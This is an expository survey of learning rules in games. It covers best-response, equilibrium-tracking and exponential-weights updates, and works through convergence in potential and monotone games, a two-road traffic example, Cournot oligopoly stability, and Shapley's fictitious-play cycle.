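# Best-response, equilibrium-tracking and exponential-weights learning rules in games

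## The games, Nash equilibrium and the common form of the three updates

A learning rule describes how players change their strategies as they repeat a game, a situation in which each player's payoff depends on what the others do. Game theory's standard prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy, but this prediction doesn't specify how players get there. Commuters choosing between roads, or firms choosing how much to produce, usually start somewhere else and adjust. Modellers commonly have them move toward a best response to current play, toward the current Nash equilibrium, or more gradually toward actions with high payoffs. The third kind of update is called a gradient or regularised step, and exponential weights is a familiar example.

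Assuming equilibrium play means assuming that players understand the whole game and correctly predict what everyone else will do. Sandholm (2015), in *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, considers this too strong an assumption in many applications, especially those with many participants. A model of how players adjust their play can assume less about them, and we can then check whether they still reach equilibrium.

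### Games with few players and games with many

An atomic game has finitely many players, and each player's choice noticeably affects the others. Player i picks a strategy x_i and receives the payoff u_i(x_i, x_{−i}), where x_{−i} stands for everyone else's strategies. Often a player has finitely many actions and may randomise over them. A mixed strategy is then a probability distribution over the actions, and u_i is the expected payoff. Some games have an equilibrium only in mixed strategies. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins a coin from the second if the sides match and loses one to the second if they differ. For any pair of definite choices, one player would gain by switching, so no such pair is an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each side with probability 1/2. In other atomic games, a strategy is a number from an interval,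 such as a firm's output.

A profile x* of strategies, one for each player, is a Nash equilibrium when, for every player i and every alternative strategy x_i,

u_i(x_i*, x_{−i}*) ≥ u_i(x_i, x_{−i}*).

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium, provided the players may use mixed strategies. He says that one profile "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first is a best response to the others' strategies in the second. An equilibrium is a profile that counters itself. The profiles that counter a given profile form a convex set, and the countering relation is preserved under limits because payoffs are continuous. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some profile counters itself. The proof does not give a procedure by which players might reach an equilibrium.

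A population game has a continuum of players, each too small to affect anyone else alone. They all choose from the same n actions, and the payoff to action i, written F_i(x), depends only on the population state x = (x_1, …, x_n), where x_i is the share of players using action i. Mixed strategies and population states are both lists of non-negative numbers that add up to one, so most formulas carry over from one setting to the other. However, the numbers in a mixed strategy are one player's probabilities of choosing each action, while those in a population state are shares of players, each of whom may be using a single action with certainty.

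A state x* is a Nash equilibrium of a population game when every action in use pays at least as much as every other action:

x_i* > 0 implies F_i(x*) ≥ F_j(x*) for all j.

Equivalently, x* is a best response to itself (Hadikhanloo, Laraki and colleagues, 2021, *Learning in Nonatomic Games, Part I*). The paper also measures how far a state x is from equilibrium by its gap, the largest value of (y − x)·F(x) over all states y. This is the total payoff that players could gain by best responding to current play if payoffs stayed as they are. The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly at equilibrium.

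Traffic models usually use costs, so the payoff here is minus the cost, and higher is always better. Suppose a unit mass of drivers travels each day between the same two towns. When a share x of them uses road A, the trip costs 2x on A and 2 − x on B, which is 1 plus the share of drivers on B. The payoffs are therefore F_A = −2x and F_B = x − 2. If x is below 2/3, road A costs less and drivers on B would gain by moving; if x is above 2/3, the reverse holds. The only Nash equilibrium is x = 2/3, where both roads cost 4/3. At an even split, A costs 1 and B costs 3/2, so the half of the population on B could each lower their cost by 1/2, and the gap is (1/2)(1/2) = 1/4.

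An equilibrium need not be good for the group. The average trip costs 4/3 at equilibrium but only 5/4 at the even split. A suitable toll on road A would remove this loss.

### Potential games and monotone games

Whether a learning rule reaches equilibrium depends heavily on the game, and two classes carry most of the positive results.

In a potential game, a single function P gives every player's gain from changing strategy. In an atomic game, when one player switches, P changes by exactly that player's change in payoff. In a population game, the partial derivatives of P are the payoffs, ∂P/∂x_i = F_i, so moving a few players from action i to action j changes P at the rate F_j − F_i, which is each mover's gain. *Learning in Large Populations With Anticipatory Payoffs* (2026) defines the potential using paths, so that the change in P between any two states equals the total payoff gain of the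 players who switch along the way.

Road networks are the standard example. Suppose that each link ℓ of a network has a delay c_ℓ that depends on how many drivers use it. An extra driver on one route slows the drivers on another route only through the links that the two routes share, and the effect in the opposite direction runs through the same links, so the two effects are equal. Sandholm shows that this symmetry is what a potential requires (for smooth payoffs), and gives the function, whose use in traffic goes back to Beckmann and co-authors in 1956:

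P(x) = − Σ_ℓ ∫₀^{u_ℓ} c_ℓ(z) dz, where u_ℓ is the number of drivers on link ℓ.

In the two-road game, the potential is P(x) = −x² − (1 − x) − (1 − x)²/2. Its slope is 2 − 3x, which is the payoff advantage of road A, and it peaks at the equilibrium, x = 2/3. The drivers' total payoff is a different function and peaks at x = 1/2.

Every maximum of P is an equilibrium, but not every equilibrium is a maximum. Sandholm's example is a coordination game with three actions, whose payoffs are x_1, 2x_2 and 3x_3. It has seven equilibria, but only the three in which everyone uses the same action are local maxima of P. Typical adjustment processes move away from the other four after a disturbance. If P is concave, as in road networks whose delays rise with traffic, the equilibria are exactly the maximisers.

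In a monotone game, actions become less rewarding, overall, as they gain users. Formally,

(y − x)·(F(y) − F(x)) ≤ 0 for all states x and y.

When part of the population switches actions, the payoffs of the actions it moves to must fall, on average, relative to those of the actions it left. If the inequality is strict whenever x and y differ, the equilibrium is unique. In an atomic game with numerical or mixed strategies, the gradients of the players' own payoffs replace F. The literature also calls these games stable or contractive; *Convergence of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics in Contractive Games* (2026), for example, uses the second term.

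Rock-paper-scissors is an example without a potential. Random pairs from a large population play the game, and each player receives 2 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. The left-hand side of the inequality is then minus half the squared distance between x and y, so the game is strictly monotone, and its only equilibrium has a third of the population on each action. If a win is worth 1 instead, the game is zero-sum and the left-hand side is zero for every pair of states. The game is then monotone but not strictly so, and whether play settles can depend on the learning rule. If a loss subtracts more than a win adds, the condition fails.

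The two-road game belongs to both classes. For two states with shares x and y on road A, the left-hand side is −3(y − x)², so the game is about as well-behaved as a modeller could choose. Failure in this game therefore counts heavily against a rule, though a rule that succeeds in it may still fail in others.

### One update with three targets

Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, write the three kinds of adjustment in a single form, for atomic and population games alike:

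x_{k+1} = (1 − γ_k) x_k + γ_k f(x_k).

Here x_k is play in round k, f(x_k) is a target that depends on it, and the step size γ_k, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the way that play moves toward the target. In a population of drivers, a fraction γ_k reconsider their road and spread themselves across the roads in the proportions given by f(x_k). A single player moves their probabilities, or their output level, the same fraction of the way to the target.

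Under the best-response update, f(x) is an optimal strategy against x. Under the equilibrium-tracking update, f(x) is a Nash equilibrium of the current game, so the target can change only if the payoffs change, for example because of a toll, or if the game has several equilibria. Under a gradient or regularised update, f(x) is either the strategy reached by one gradient step from x or the strategy that maximises payoff minus a regulariser, a convex penalty that makes the choice less extreme.

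When drivers are evenly split, the best-response target is x = 1 (everyone on road A), the equilibrium-tracking target is 2/3, and one exponential-weights step with learning rate 1 gives a target of about 0.62. With γ = 0.1, the next day's share on road A is therefore 0.55, 0.517 or 0.512, respectively. All three rules move the share in the same direction, which is unsurprising in a game with two actions. With three or more actions, they can move it in different directions.

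Writing the three updates in a common form does not establish whether they converge. Maheshwari and colleagues require that f leave a state unchanged exactly when that state is a Nash equilibrium, and they assume, citing other work for particular games, that the continuous-time version of the rule converges. This assumption is reasonable for their purpose, which is to study payments that adapt while players learn. Anyone who uses the form for a particular game and rule has to check both conditions.

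### Small steps and continuous time

Subtracting x_k from both sides of the update gives x_{k+1} − x_k = γ_k (f(x_k) − x_k). If γ_k counts as the amount of time that passes during the round, then play changes at the rate f(x) − x, and as the steps shrink the update approaches the differential equation

dx/dt = f(x) − x.

Play moves straight toward its target at a speed equal to the remaining distance. The update is Euler's method, the simplest numerical scheme for solving this differential equation. The continuous version is easier to analyse because we can use calculus to show directly that a potential rises or a gap falls along the path.

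The two-road game shows how close the discrete and continuous versions are. Everyone starts on road B, and the best-response update has road A as its target as long as x is below 2/3. In continuous time x(t) = 1 − e^{−t}, which gives 0.632 at time 1. Over the same unit of time, a hundred steps of size 0.01 end at 0.634, and ten steps of 0.1 end at 0.651. Two steps of 0.5 end at 0.75, which is past the equilibrium, so the discrete path then turns back.

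Small steps work because the state hardly moves over a short stretch of time, so many successive steps aim at nearly the same target. If choices also contain chance, the random errors largely cancel within that stretch. *Stochastic Approximations and Differential Inclusions* (Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sorin, 2005) gives conditions for steps that shrink over time. The step sizes must go to zero, their sum must be infinite, and the accumulated noise over any fixed stretch of time must vanish. The sum of the steps measures elapsed time, so if it were finite, the process could stall before reaching its target. For example, with γ_k = 1/(k+1)² for k = 1, 2, 3, …, a player who moves toward a fixed target never covers more than half of the distance, since (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)… equals 1/2. With steps of 1/(k+1), the remaining distance shrinks to zero.

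The best-response target jumps when a different action becomes best, and it is not unique when two actions tie. The differential equation therefore becomes a differential inclusion, which allows any of several directions at such points. The theorem of Benaïm and colleagues covers this case, including fictitious play, in which players best respond to the average of all past play. That average follows the common form with step size 1/(k+1).

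Many models keep the step size constant, which gives a weaker guarantee. Roth and Sandholm (2012) prove in *Stochastic Approximations with Constant Step Size and Differential Inclusions* that, over any finite time span, a process with small enough steps stays close to some solution of the continuous system with probability near one. Behavior over an infinite time span requires a separate theorem. The same is true of a large but finite population. If N drivers reconsider at random moments, each switch moves the state by 1/N and, by the law of large numbers, the path stays close to the solution for any fixed length of time. But if drivers always have some chance of switching to any road, the population will eventually visit every possible state, including those the differential equation would never reach.

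Exponential weights usually runs with γ = 1 and relies on a small learning rate, instead of a small step, to keep each update small. *A unified stochastic approximation framework for learning in games* (2022) models such rules with a different equation, in which each action's score accumulates payoff over time and a fixed map turns the scores into play.

### What to ask of a rule

Three questions apply to any of these updates: what players must know to follow it, where it can stop, and whether it gets there.

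Sandholm ranks rules by the data they use. The least demanding need one current payoff, or two for a comparison. Others need the current payoffs of all actions, and he doubts that players could typically learn more than that, such as the average payoff in the population. A separate and heavier requirement is to know the payoff functions themselves, in order to work out payoffs at states that have not occurred. A driver can best respond using today's travel times for both roads, but computing the 2/3 that equilibrium tracking aims at requires knowing how each road's travel time depends on traffic.

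A rule can stop only at a fixed point, a state with f(x) = x, but not every fixed point is an equilibrium. If drivers only copy one another and all start on road A, they stay there, even though each has a cost of 2 and would have a cost of 1 on the empty road. An equilibrium that is a fixed point may not attract play that starts elsewhere, so whether play reaches it is a separate question.

Convergence to equilibrium also has two meanings. Last-iterate convergence means that current play approaches equilibrium, while time-average convergence means that the average of play so far does. Suppose that the share of drivers on road A alternates between 1/3 and 1. The average is the equilibrium share, 2/3, but the share on any given day is never 2/3, and trips cost 5/3 on average instead of 4/3. Fictitious play can produce a more extreme version of this. In a two-player example in *When Is a Game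 a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), at every step each player's strategy is a single action that an opponent could exploit to the greatest possible extent, while the exploitability of the average goes to zero.

The average is a good answer for someone computing an equilibrium, but not for someone modeling what players do each day. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) likewise notes that players who learn while they play need guarantees on their current strategies. Such guarantees can require more rounds. In two-player zero-sum games where players see only the payoffs of the actions they take, the best possible error after t rounds shrinks like t^{−1/2} for the average but only like t^{−1/4} for the last iterate, if the guarantee must hold with high probability, according to results reviewed in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum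 Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026). Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes 10,000 times as many rounds for the last iterate, compared with 100 times as many for the average. The paper's algorithm recovers the faster rate for the last iterate when players also observe their opponent's actions.

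## Best-response updating: how to run it and when it converges

In the best-response update, a player moves toward the strategy that would give the highest payoff if everyone else kept playing as they are now. The update is x_{k+1} = (1 − γ_k) x_k + γ_k b(x_k), where b(x) is a best response to current play x and γ_k sets how far play moves. The other players are usually revising their strategies too, and the rule doesn't account for this. Whether play converges therefore depends on who moves in each round and how far, neither of which the formula specifies.

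### The procedure and its variants

In an atomic game, b(x) lists a best response b_i(x) for each player i, which is a strategy y_i that maximises u_i(y_i, x_{−i}). In a population game, b(x) is a state y that maximises y·F(x), so everyone who revises chooses an action with the highest current payoff. One round runs as follows.

1. Work out what each available strategy would pay against current play x_k.
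2. Pick who revises in this round: one player, or all of them.
3. Find a best response for each reviser, with a fixed rule for ties.
4. Move each reviser the fraction γ_k of the way there.
5. Compute the gap, and stop once it is small enough.

Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025) point out in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* that players who move one at a time must agree on an order. Moving all at once requires no coordination. Either way, players need to know their own payoffs and what the others are currently doing, but not the others' payoffs.

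With γ = 1, revisers move all the way to the best response. A smaller constant step suits a population in which the same fraction of people reconsider each day, or a firm that changes its output gradually. Shrinking steps suit players who learn from a growing record, since γ_k = 1/(k+1) gives every past round equal weight. *Inducing Social Optimality in Games via Adaptive Incentive Design* (Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2022) requires the steps to have an infinite sum and their squares to have a finite sum, and 1/(k+1) meets both conditions.

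The idea goes back to Cournot, whose 1838 model has two producers of mineral water who take turns to choose the output that maximises profit given the other's output. A century and a half later, Gilboa and Matsui (1991), in *Social Stability and Equilibrium*, applied it to large populations whose members meet at random to play a game. Each person is too small to affect the rest, much like a shopper who takes prices as given, and so has no reason to worry about retaliation. In any short interval, only a small fraction of people notice the current pattern of behaviour and switch to a best response. Play then moves continuously:

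dx/dt ∈ BR(x) − x,

where BR(x) is the set of all best responses to x, and the sign ∈ allows for ties. Gilboa and Matsui's own version also allows for imprecise observation. Play may head toward a best response to any state within a small distance of the true one.

### Where play can stop

The fixed points of the update are exactly the Nash equilibria, for any step size γ > 0. If the update leaves x unchanged, then x = (1 − γ)x + γb for some best response b to x, so b = x. This makes x a best response to itself, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, if x is an equilibrium, it is one of the best responses to itself, and choosing it as the target leaves play unchanged. The same result holds when players move in turn, if a fixed point means a state that no player's turn would change.

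Breaking ties can move play away from an equilibrium. On the two roads, where A costs 2x and B costs 2 − x, both cost the same at the equilibrium x = 2/3, so every split of the drivers is a best response. A program that breaks ties in favour of road A would then move x from 2/3 to 0.7 if γ = 0.1. Gilboa and Matsui saw this as a problem for the equilibrium itself, because perfectly rational players have no compelling reason to keep the exact proportions it requires when several actions are equally good. A strict equilibrium, at which every player has only one best response, doesn't have this problem. They show that play cannot drift away from a strict equilibrium if people's observation errors are small enough.

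### Three step sizes on two roads

The best response is road A when x is below 2/3 and road B when it is above. With full jumps, if all drivers start on road B, they all switch to A, find it crowded, and all switch back. The share on A keeps alternating between 0 and 1, and every driver's travel time is 2 every day, compared with 4/3 at equilibrium. The time average of the share also misses the equilibrium, approaching 1/2 instead of 2/3.

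With γ = 0.1, the rule is x_{k+1} = 0.9x_k + 0.1 below 2/3 and x_{k+1} = 0.9x_k above it. From x = 0, the share rises to 0.1, 0.19 and 0.271, and reaches 0.613 on the ninth update. The next values are 0.651, 0.686, 0.618 and 0.656. An update from just below 2/3 takes the share to just below 0.7, and an update from just above 2/3 takes it to just above 0.6. Once the share is between 0.60 and 0.70, it therefore stays in that range but keeps moving. For any constant γ, the final band has width γ and runs from 2(1 − γ)/3 to 2(1 − γ)/3 + γ. With γ = 1, this is the whole range from 0 to 1. Whether a band of width 0.1 matters depends on the application. Inside it, drivers could gain at most 0.08 in total by best responding, compared with 2 when everyone is on road B.

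With γ_k = 1/(k+1), the band shrinks to a point. Starting from an even split at k = 1, the share on A goes 0.5, 0.75, 0.5, 0.625, 0.7, 0.583, and in round k it is always within 1/(2k) of 2/3. By round 100 it is 0.665. The share keeps crossing the equilibrium, but each crossing overshoots by at most 2γ_k/3. It can't stall on one side, because the steps add up to infinity.

The payoffs are the same in all three cases. The continuous version moves from x = 0 to exactly 2/3 by time ln 3 (about 1.1) and stays there. So the endless flipping happens because everyone reacts at once to the same out-of-date information.

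### Cournot competition and the number of firms

In Cournot competition the safe step size depends on the number of players. Suppose that n identical firms choose outputs q_1, …, q_n, the price is a − bQ, where Q is total output, and each unit costs c to produce. Firm i's profit is q_i(a − bQ − c), so its best response is

b_i(q) = (a − c)/(2b) − ½ Σ_{j≠i} q_j,

or zero if this is negative. When the others together produce one more unit, the firm cuts its own output by half a unit. At equilibrium every firm produces q* = (a − c)/(b(n + 1)).

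Let e_i = q_i − q* be firm i's distance from equilibrium, and E the sum of these distances. If all firms move a fraction γ of the way to their best responses, then

e_i′ = (1 − γ/2) e_i − (γ/2) E,

where the prime marks the next round. Differences between firms shrink by the factor 1 − γ/2 every round, which causes no trouble. Adding up the equation over the n firms gives the total:

E′ = (1 − γ(n + 1)/2) E.

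This shrinks only if the factor lies between −1 and 1, which means that γ must be below 4/(n + 1).

| Number of firms | Factor on E with full jumps | Steps that converge |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1/2 | any γ up to 1 |
| 3 | −1 | γ below 1 |
| 4 | −3/2 | γ below 0.8 |
| 9 | −4 | γ below 0.4 |
| 19 | −9 | γ below 0.2 |

The full-jump column contains a result that economists usually credit to Theocharis (1960). Villanova, Paradís and colleagues (2012) summarise it as stability with two sellers and oscillation with three, and Puu (2006) adds that equilibrium becomes unstable with four. According to Puu (2008), Palander had already presented much of the argument at a conference in 1936. Adding firms is destabilising because, when total output is too high, every firm cuts back as though it alone were responding. Together the cuts overshoot, and the overshoot grows with the number of firms.

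Strictly, outputs diverge only in the linear formula. Puu notes that neither Palander nor Theocharis dealt with what happens far from equilibrium, where the formula would give negative outputs and prices. For example, suppose that the price is 70 minus total output (and never below zero) and each unit costs 10. Four firms then have an equilibrium output of 12 each. If they all start at 11 and make full jumps, they go to 13.5, 9.75, 15.4 and 6.9, with swings that grow by half each time, until the formula gives a negative output. From then on, all four alternate between producing nothing and producing 30 each, which pushes the price to zero. With γ = 0.5, they go from 11 to 12.25 and then 11.94, and quickly settle at 12.

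The result assumes that every firm follows the same naive rule. *On the stability of the Cournot equilibrium* (2011) mixes best-responding firms with firms that play the equilibrium quantity or are fully rational, and recovers the three-firm threshold as a special case. In the equation for E, firms that always produce q* contribute nothing, so only the number of best-responders matters.

Cournot competition also shows that monotonicity does not guarantee that discrete best-response updating converges. The game satisfies the monotonicity condition with a margin, since for b = 1 the left-hand side of the inequality is at most minus the squared distance between the two output profiles. Games with such a margin are called strongly monotone. *A variational inequality framework for network games* (2017) shows that, for players with quadratic costs, strong monotonicity makes the continuous best-response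 dynamic converge. It also gives a counterexample in which the discrete version fails to converge, whether players move together or in turn. *Convergence Analysis of the Best Response Algorithm for Time-Varying Games* (2023) shows that play with simultaneous full jumps approaches equilibrium exponentially fast if m > L√(N − 1), where N is the number of players, m is the margin in the monotonicity condition and L bounds how strongly the others' choices affect a player's marginal cost. This condition becomes harder to meet as players are added, as in Cournot competition, and in the paper's experiments play can cycle when it fails.

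### Moving one at a time in potential games

Overshooting of this kind disappears in potential games if only one player moves at a time. Suppose a game has finitely many players and actions and a potential P, and players switch actions one at a time, only when switching strictly raises their own payoff. Every switch raises P by the mover's gain, so play can never return to an earlier action profile. Since there are finitely many profiles, the switching must end. If every player who could gain eventually gets a turn, it can end only at a profile where no player can gain by switching, which is a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium.

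The proof works for any strict improvement, not only best responses. The improvement must be strict because a player who switches between tied actions leaves the potential P unchanged and could keep switching forever. Players must also move one at a time. When all drivers switch from road A back to road B at once, each expects to gain, but P falls from −1 to −1.5.

Suppose there are 30 drivers instead of a continuum, and each counts their own car when comparing roads. If they all start on road B and decide in turn, a driver on B gains by switching as long as A has 19 or fewer cars. Exactly 20 drivers switch, after which nobody wants to move, so the share on A is 2/3. If all 30 instead decide at once with full jumps, they flip between the roads as before. The proof gives only a very weak bound on the time sequential updating takes, since 30 drivers have 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible profiles,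 though 20 switches are enough here.

Outputs in Cournot competition are not limited to finitely many values, but a similar argument works. With a − c = 60 and b = 1, the game has the potential

P(q) = 60 Σ q_i − Σ q_i² − Σ_{i<j} q_i q_j.

A firm that moves to its best response raises P by at least the square of the change in its output. Since P has a maximum, the squared changes have a finite sum, so the changes must shrink to zero if the firms keep taking turns. Four firms that start at 11 and move in turn choose 13.5, 12.25, 11.63 and 11.31 in the first round, and then approach 12. Taking turns converges for any number of firms, including numbers for which moving simultaneously does not.

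### Two players who keep missing each other

Simultaneous best-response updating can fail to converge even when the players have identical payoffs. *On Best-Response Dynamics in Potential Games* (Swenson, Murray and Kar, 2017) gives an example in which two players each choose A or B. Both receive 1 if they both choose A, 2 if they both choose B, and nothing if they differ. If the first player starts with A and the second with B, each best responds by copying the other's last choice, so they play B and A in the next round, then A and B again. They never earn anything, although either could end the cycle by keeping the same action for one round.

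This is common in larger games too. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues draw the potential of each action profile at random and let both players switch to their best responses at the same time. They prove that if the number of actions is large enough, play enters a cycle of length two within log ε / log(3/4) steps, with probability at least 1 − ε. For 95% probability, that is about ten steps. If the cycle alternates between (a, b) and (a′, b′), then (a, b′) and (a′, b) are both Nash equilibria, so at each step the two players are playing their parts of different equilibria.

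When two players update simultaneously, the first player's action today responds to the second player's action yesterday, which responded to the first player's action the day before. Play therefore splits into two separate chains of alternating best responses. Because only one player moves at a time within a chain, each chain raises the potential until it reaches an equilibrium. Play settles if both chains end at the same equilibrium; otherwise the players stay mismatched forever. A random game with many actions has many equilibria, so the chains are likely to end at different ones. With three players, each player responds to two others, so play no longer splits into separate chains. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues find in simulations that play then reaches an equilibrium with a probability that approaches one as the number of actions grows.

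Partial steps also let the two players in the small example converge, provided that they can randomise. Let x_1 and x_2 be their probabilities of choosing B. B is a player's best response if the other player's probability of B is above 1/3. From x_1 = 0 and x_2 = 1, steps of 0.1 take them to 0.344 and 0.656 after four rounds. B is now the best response for both, and they move steadily toward the better equilibrium. This equilibrium is strict, so the target stops changing and the remaining distance falls by 10% a round. A constant step therefore converges here, although it did not in the two-road example.

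### Why the continuous dynamic converges

For a large population, two short calculations show convergence in continuous time. Hadikhanloo and colleagues present both and credit the results largely to earlier work by Hofbauer and Sandholm.

In a potential game, the slope of P is the payoff vector F. Along the dynamic, dx/dt = b − x for some best response b, so

dP/dt = F(x)·(b − x) = Gap(x).

The potential P rises at a rate equal to the gap. It keeps rising until play reaches an equilibrium, and since it cannot rise without limit, every state that play keeps returning close to must be an equilibrium. In the two-road game at an even split, the potential's slope is 1/2 and x also moves at speed 1/2, so P rises at the rate 1/4, which is the gap found earlier. We can't tell from this argument alone how fast play converges or, if there are several equilibria, which one it reaches.

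In a monotone game there may be no potential, so we follow the gap itself, F(x)·(b − x). It changes for three reasons: payoffs change, current play changes, and the best response b may change. The last has no effect to first order, because b already maximises y·F(x) and a small change in an optimal choice makes no difference to the maximum. (Economists call this the envelope theorem.) With v = dx/dt = b − x, and DF for the matrix of payoff derivatives, what remains is

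d Gap/dt = v·DF(x)v − F(x)·v = v·DF(x)v − Gap(x).

If payoffs are continuously differentiable, monotonicity means that v·DF(x)v is never positive. Hence the gap falls at a rate of at least its own size, and

Gap(x(t)) ≤ e^{−t} Gap(x(0)).

After five units of time, less than 1% of the initial gap is left. In the two-road game, the gap closes faster than this bound guarantees. Starting from x = 0, the gap is 3e^{−2t} − e^{−t}, which reaches zero at time ln 3.

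The bound also covers borderline games. *Solving Monotone Variational Inequalities with Best Response Dynamics* (Chen, Kizilkale and Arcak, 2024) gives a traffic example with three routes, in which traffic lights make the delay on one route depend on flows elsewhere. Since the shares sum to one, we can write the three delays as 2 + x_2 − x_3, 2 + x_3 − x_1 and 2 + x_1 − x_2. This game is equivalent to zero-sum rock-paper-scissors. The term v·DF(x)v is zero, and the gap falls exactly as e^{−t} while play spirals in to one third of the traffic on each route.

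Chen and colleagues extend the proof from population shares to any closed, bounded and convex set of feasible states, for example one in which a road has a maximum capacity. They also note that, in a potential game, the dynamic is the continuous form of the Frank–Wolfe method, which maximises a function by repeatedly solving a linear approximation of the problem and moving part of the way to the solution. When a transport planner uses this method to compute an equilibrium, each step moves some drivers to their best routes given current traffic, as best-response updating does.

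The proofs assume that players respond to accurate, current payoffs. If the game is strongly monotone, small errors do limited harm. Chen and colleagues bound the distance from equilibrium in terms of the size of the disturbances and, for errors in costs, how fast they change. If both go to zero, play converges. Hankins, Certório and colleagues (2025), in *Nash Equilibrium Learning In Large Populations With First Order Payoff Modifications*, study payoffs that reach players smoothed, delayed or adjusted for recent trends. They show that, under conditions on the game and the adjustment, play approaches the set of best responses to the payoffs players perceive. They prove the stronger result that play approaches the Nash equilibria for several smoother rules, but not for best-response updating.

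We can use the results of Benaïm and co-authors to carry convergence over from the continuous dynamic to discrete rounds with shrinking steps in the games above. In potential games, this needs a mild condition on the values that P takes at equilibria. Convergence does not carry over to full jumps in general, as in the example with two roads.

### How fast play converges in potential games

The potential argument doesn't give a rate of convergence, and finding one for atomic games with mixed strategies was an open problem until Swenson and colleagues solved it. Harris had proved an exponential rate for zero-sum games and conjectured one for potential games. The rate is hard to establish because play can reach a mixed equilibrium, stay there for any length of time, and then leave.

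In the mixed equilibrium of the small coordination game, each player chooses B with probability 1/3. Suppose the first player starts with probability 1/2 on B and the second with probability 0. The first player's best response is A and the second's is B, so the two probabilities move toward each other and both reach 1/3 at time 0.405. Both players are then indifferent, and the differential inclusion allows them to stay there forever or leave at any moment for either of the other equilibria.

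Swenson and colleagues prove that such starting points are exceptional. Their theorem applies to the continuous dynamic in games with finitely many players and actions that have a weighted potential, which means that each player's gain from switching is a positive constant times the change in a common function. The game must also be regular. At every equilibrium, no player may have an unused action that is as good as the ones in use, and the matrix of second derivatives of the potential, taken over the probabilities of the actions in use, must be invertible. Then, from almost every starting point, play follows a unique path to an equilibrium in definite actions, and its distance from the set of equilibria is at most

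c e^{−t},

where c depends on the game and the starting point. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have zero volume. A companion paper shows that almost every potential game is regular in the same sense.

The proof must show that almost no starting points lead to mixed equilibria. Near a fully mixed equilibrium, the potential rises at a rate at least proportional to the distance from it, while its value differs from the equilibrium value by at most a multiple of the squared distance. A path that converges to the equilibrium must therefore arrive in finite time, since on an endless approach the potential would rise past its equilibrium value. But the dynamic cannot carry a set of positive volume into a set of zero volume in finite time, so only a negligible set of starting points leads to such an equilibrium. (Equilibria in which only some players mix need a further step, which projects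 them into a smaller game.) All other paths approach a pure equilibrium. In a regular game this equilibrium is strict, so it is the only best response to all nearby play. Once play is close enough, the equation becomes dx/dt = x* − x, and the distance to x* shrinks exactly as e^{−t}.

The exponent is the same in all these games, but the constant c varies, and a large c can make the guarantee weak in practice. Swenson and colleagues note that c can be arbitrarily large for games that are close to irregular ones. For the exceptional starting points, c also depends on the path. If the two players stay at the mixed equilibrium for ten units of time before leaving, c must be about e^{10}, or 22,000, times larger.

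The theorem does not apply to population games such as the two-road game, where play can settle at a mixed state. In an atomic game, the potential is linear in each player's own probabilities, so a fully mixed equilibrium of a regular atomic game is a saddle point, with higher potential in some directions. The potential of the two-road game is curved and peaks at 2/3, and play ends there from every starting point.

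## Best-response cycles and the speed of fictitious play

Outside potential and monotone games, best-response updating may never settle. If players are still switching actions after a thousand rounds, they may be in a permanent cycle or only converging slowly. With full jumps, a cycle is easy to detect when players move in a fixed order and break ties by a fixed rule. Each move then depends only on the current actions and whose turn it is, so play repeats forever once the same actions recur at the same player's turn. In fictitious play, the average that players respond to keeps changing even when their actions cycle. There it helps to track how the lengths of runs grow, where a run is a stretch of rounds in which nobody switches.

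### Shapley's three-action game

Fictitious play converges when two players have two actions each, at least under a suitable rule for ties. In 1964, Shapley showed in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* that it can fail to converge when each player has three. In his numerical example, two players each choose a number from 1 to 3. The first player earns 1 if the numbers match. The second earns 1 if their number is one below the first player's, counting 3 as one below 1. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each number with probability 1/3.

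Suppose both players start at 1. The second player does better by switching to 3, the first then switches to 3, and the second moves to 2. Continuing this way, play cycles through the pairs (1,1), (1,3), (3,3), (3,2), (2,2), (2,1) and back to (1,1). In fictitious play, a player switches only when the new action's total payoff against all past play exceeds that of the current action. If players keep their current action when tied, they play successive pairs for 1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 19, 29, 44 and 66 rounds. The ratio between successive run lengths tends to about 1.466, the real root of θ³ − θ² = 1, so each tour of the six pairs eventually lasts almost ten times as long as the one before.

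The run that has just ended makes up about 32% of all play so far, no matter how long the game has lasted, so the average strategies cannot converge. Each action's share of play keeps moving between about 13% and 59%, and the gap of the average strategies is about 0.28 at every switch.

Shapley's proof covers a whole class of games in which only the order of the payoffs matters. Suppose that, against any given action of the opponent, a player's three actions give payoffs of a, b and c in some order, with a > b > c. While the players are at (1,1), the first player's action 3 falls behind action 1 by a − c per round. After the second player moves to 3, action 3 catches up by a − b per round. The first player switches only when action 3 has caught up, so the run at (1,3) must be at least (a − c)/(a − b) times as long as the run at (1,1). With payoffs of 2, 1 and 0, every run is at least twice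 as long as the last. In the numerical example b equals c, so the bound is 1 and Shapley needed a finer argument.

The cycle does not depend on how players break ties, and it also occurs when they take turns or adjust in continuous time. *Fictitious Play in 3x3 Games* (2007) reports that Jordan found a similar cycle in a game with three players and two actions each, and that Cowan found a game in which fictitious play is chaotic. In a family of three-action games studied in *Fictitious Play in 3×3 games* (2009), many starting points lead to Shapley's cycle, but some do not.

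Players who fail to converge are not necessarily worse off. In every round of Shapley's cycle, exactly one player earns 1, so together they earn 1 per round, compared with 2/3 at equilibrium. Goldberg et al. (2011) also cite a result by Conitzer that limits how far the averages can be from equilibrium in any two-player game with payoffs between 0 and 1. After t rounds of fictitious play, neither player could gain more than (t + 1)/(2t), which approaches 1/2 as t grows, by best responding to the other's average. In Shapley's example, the possible gains at a switch are about 0.06 and 0.22.

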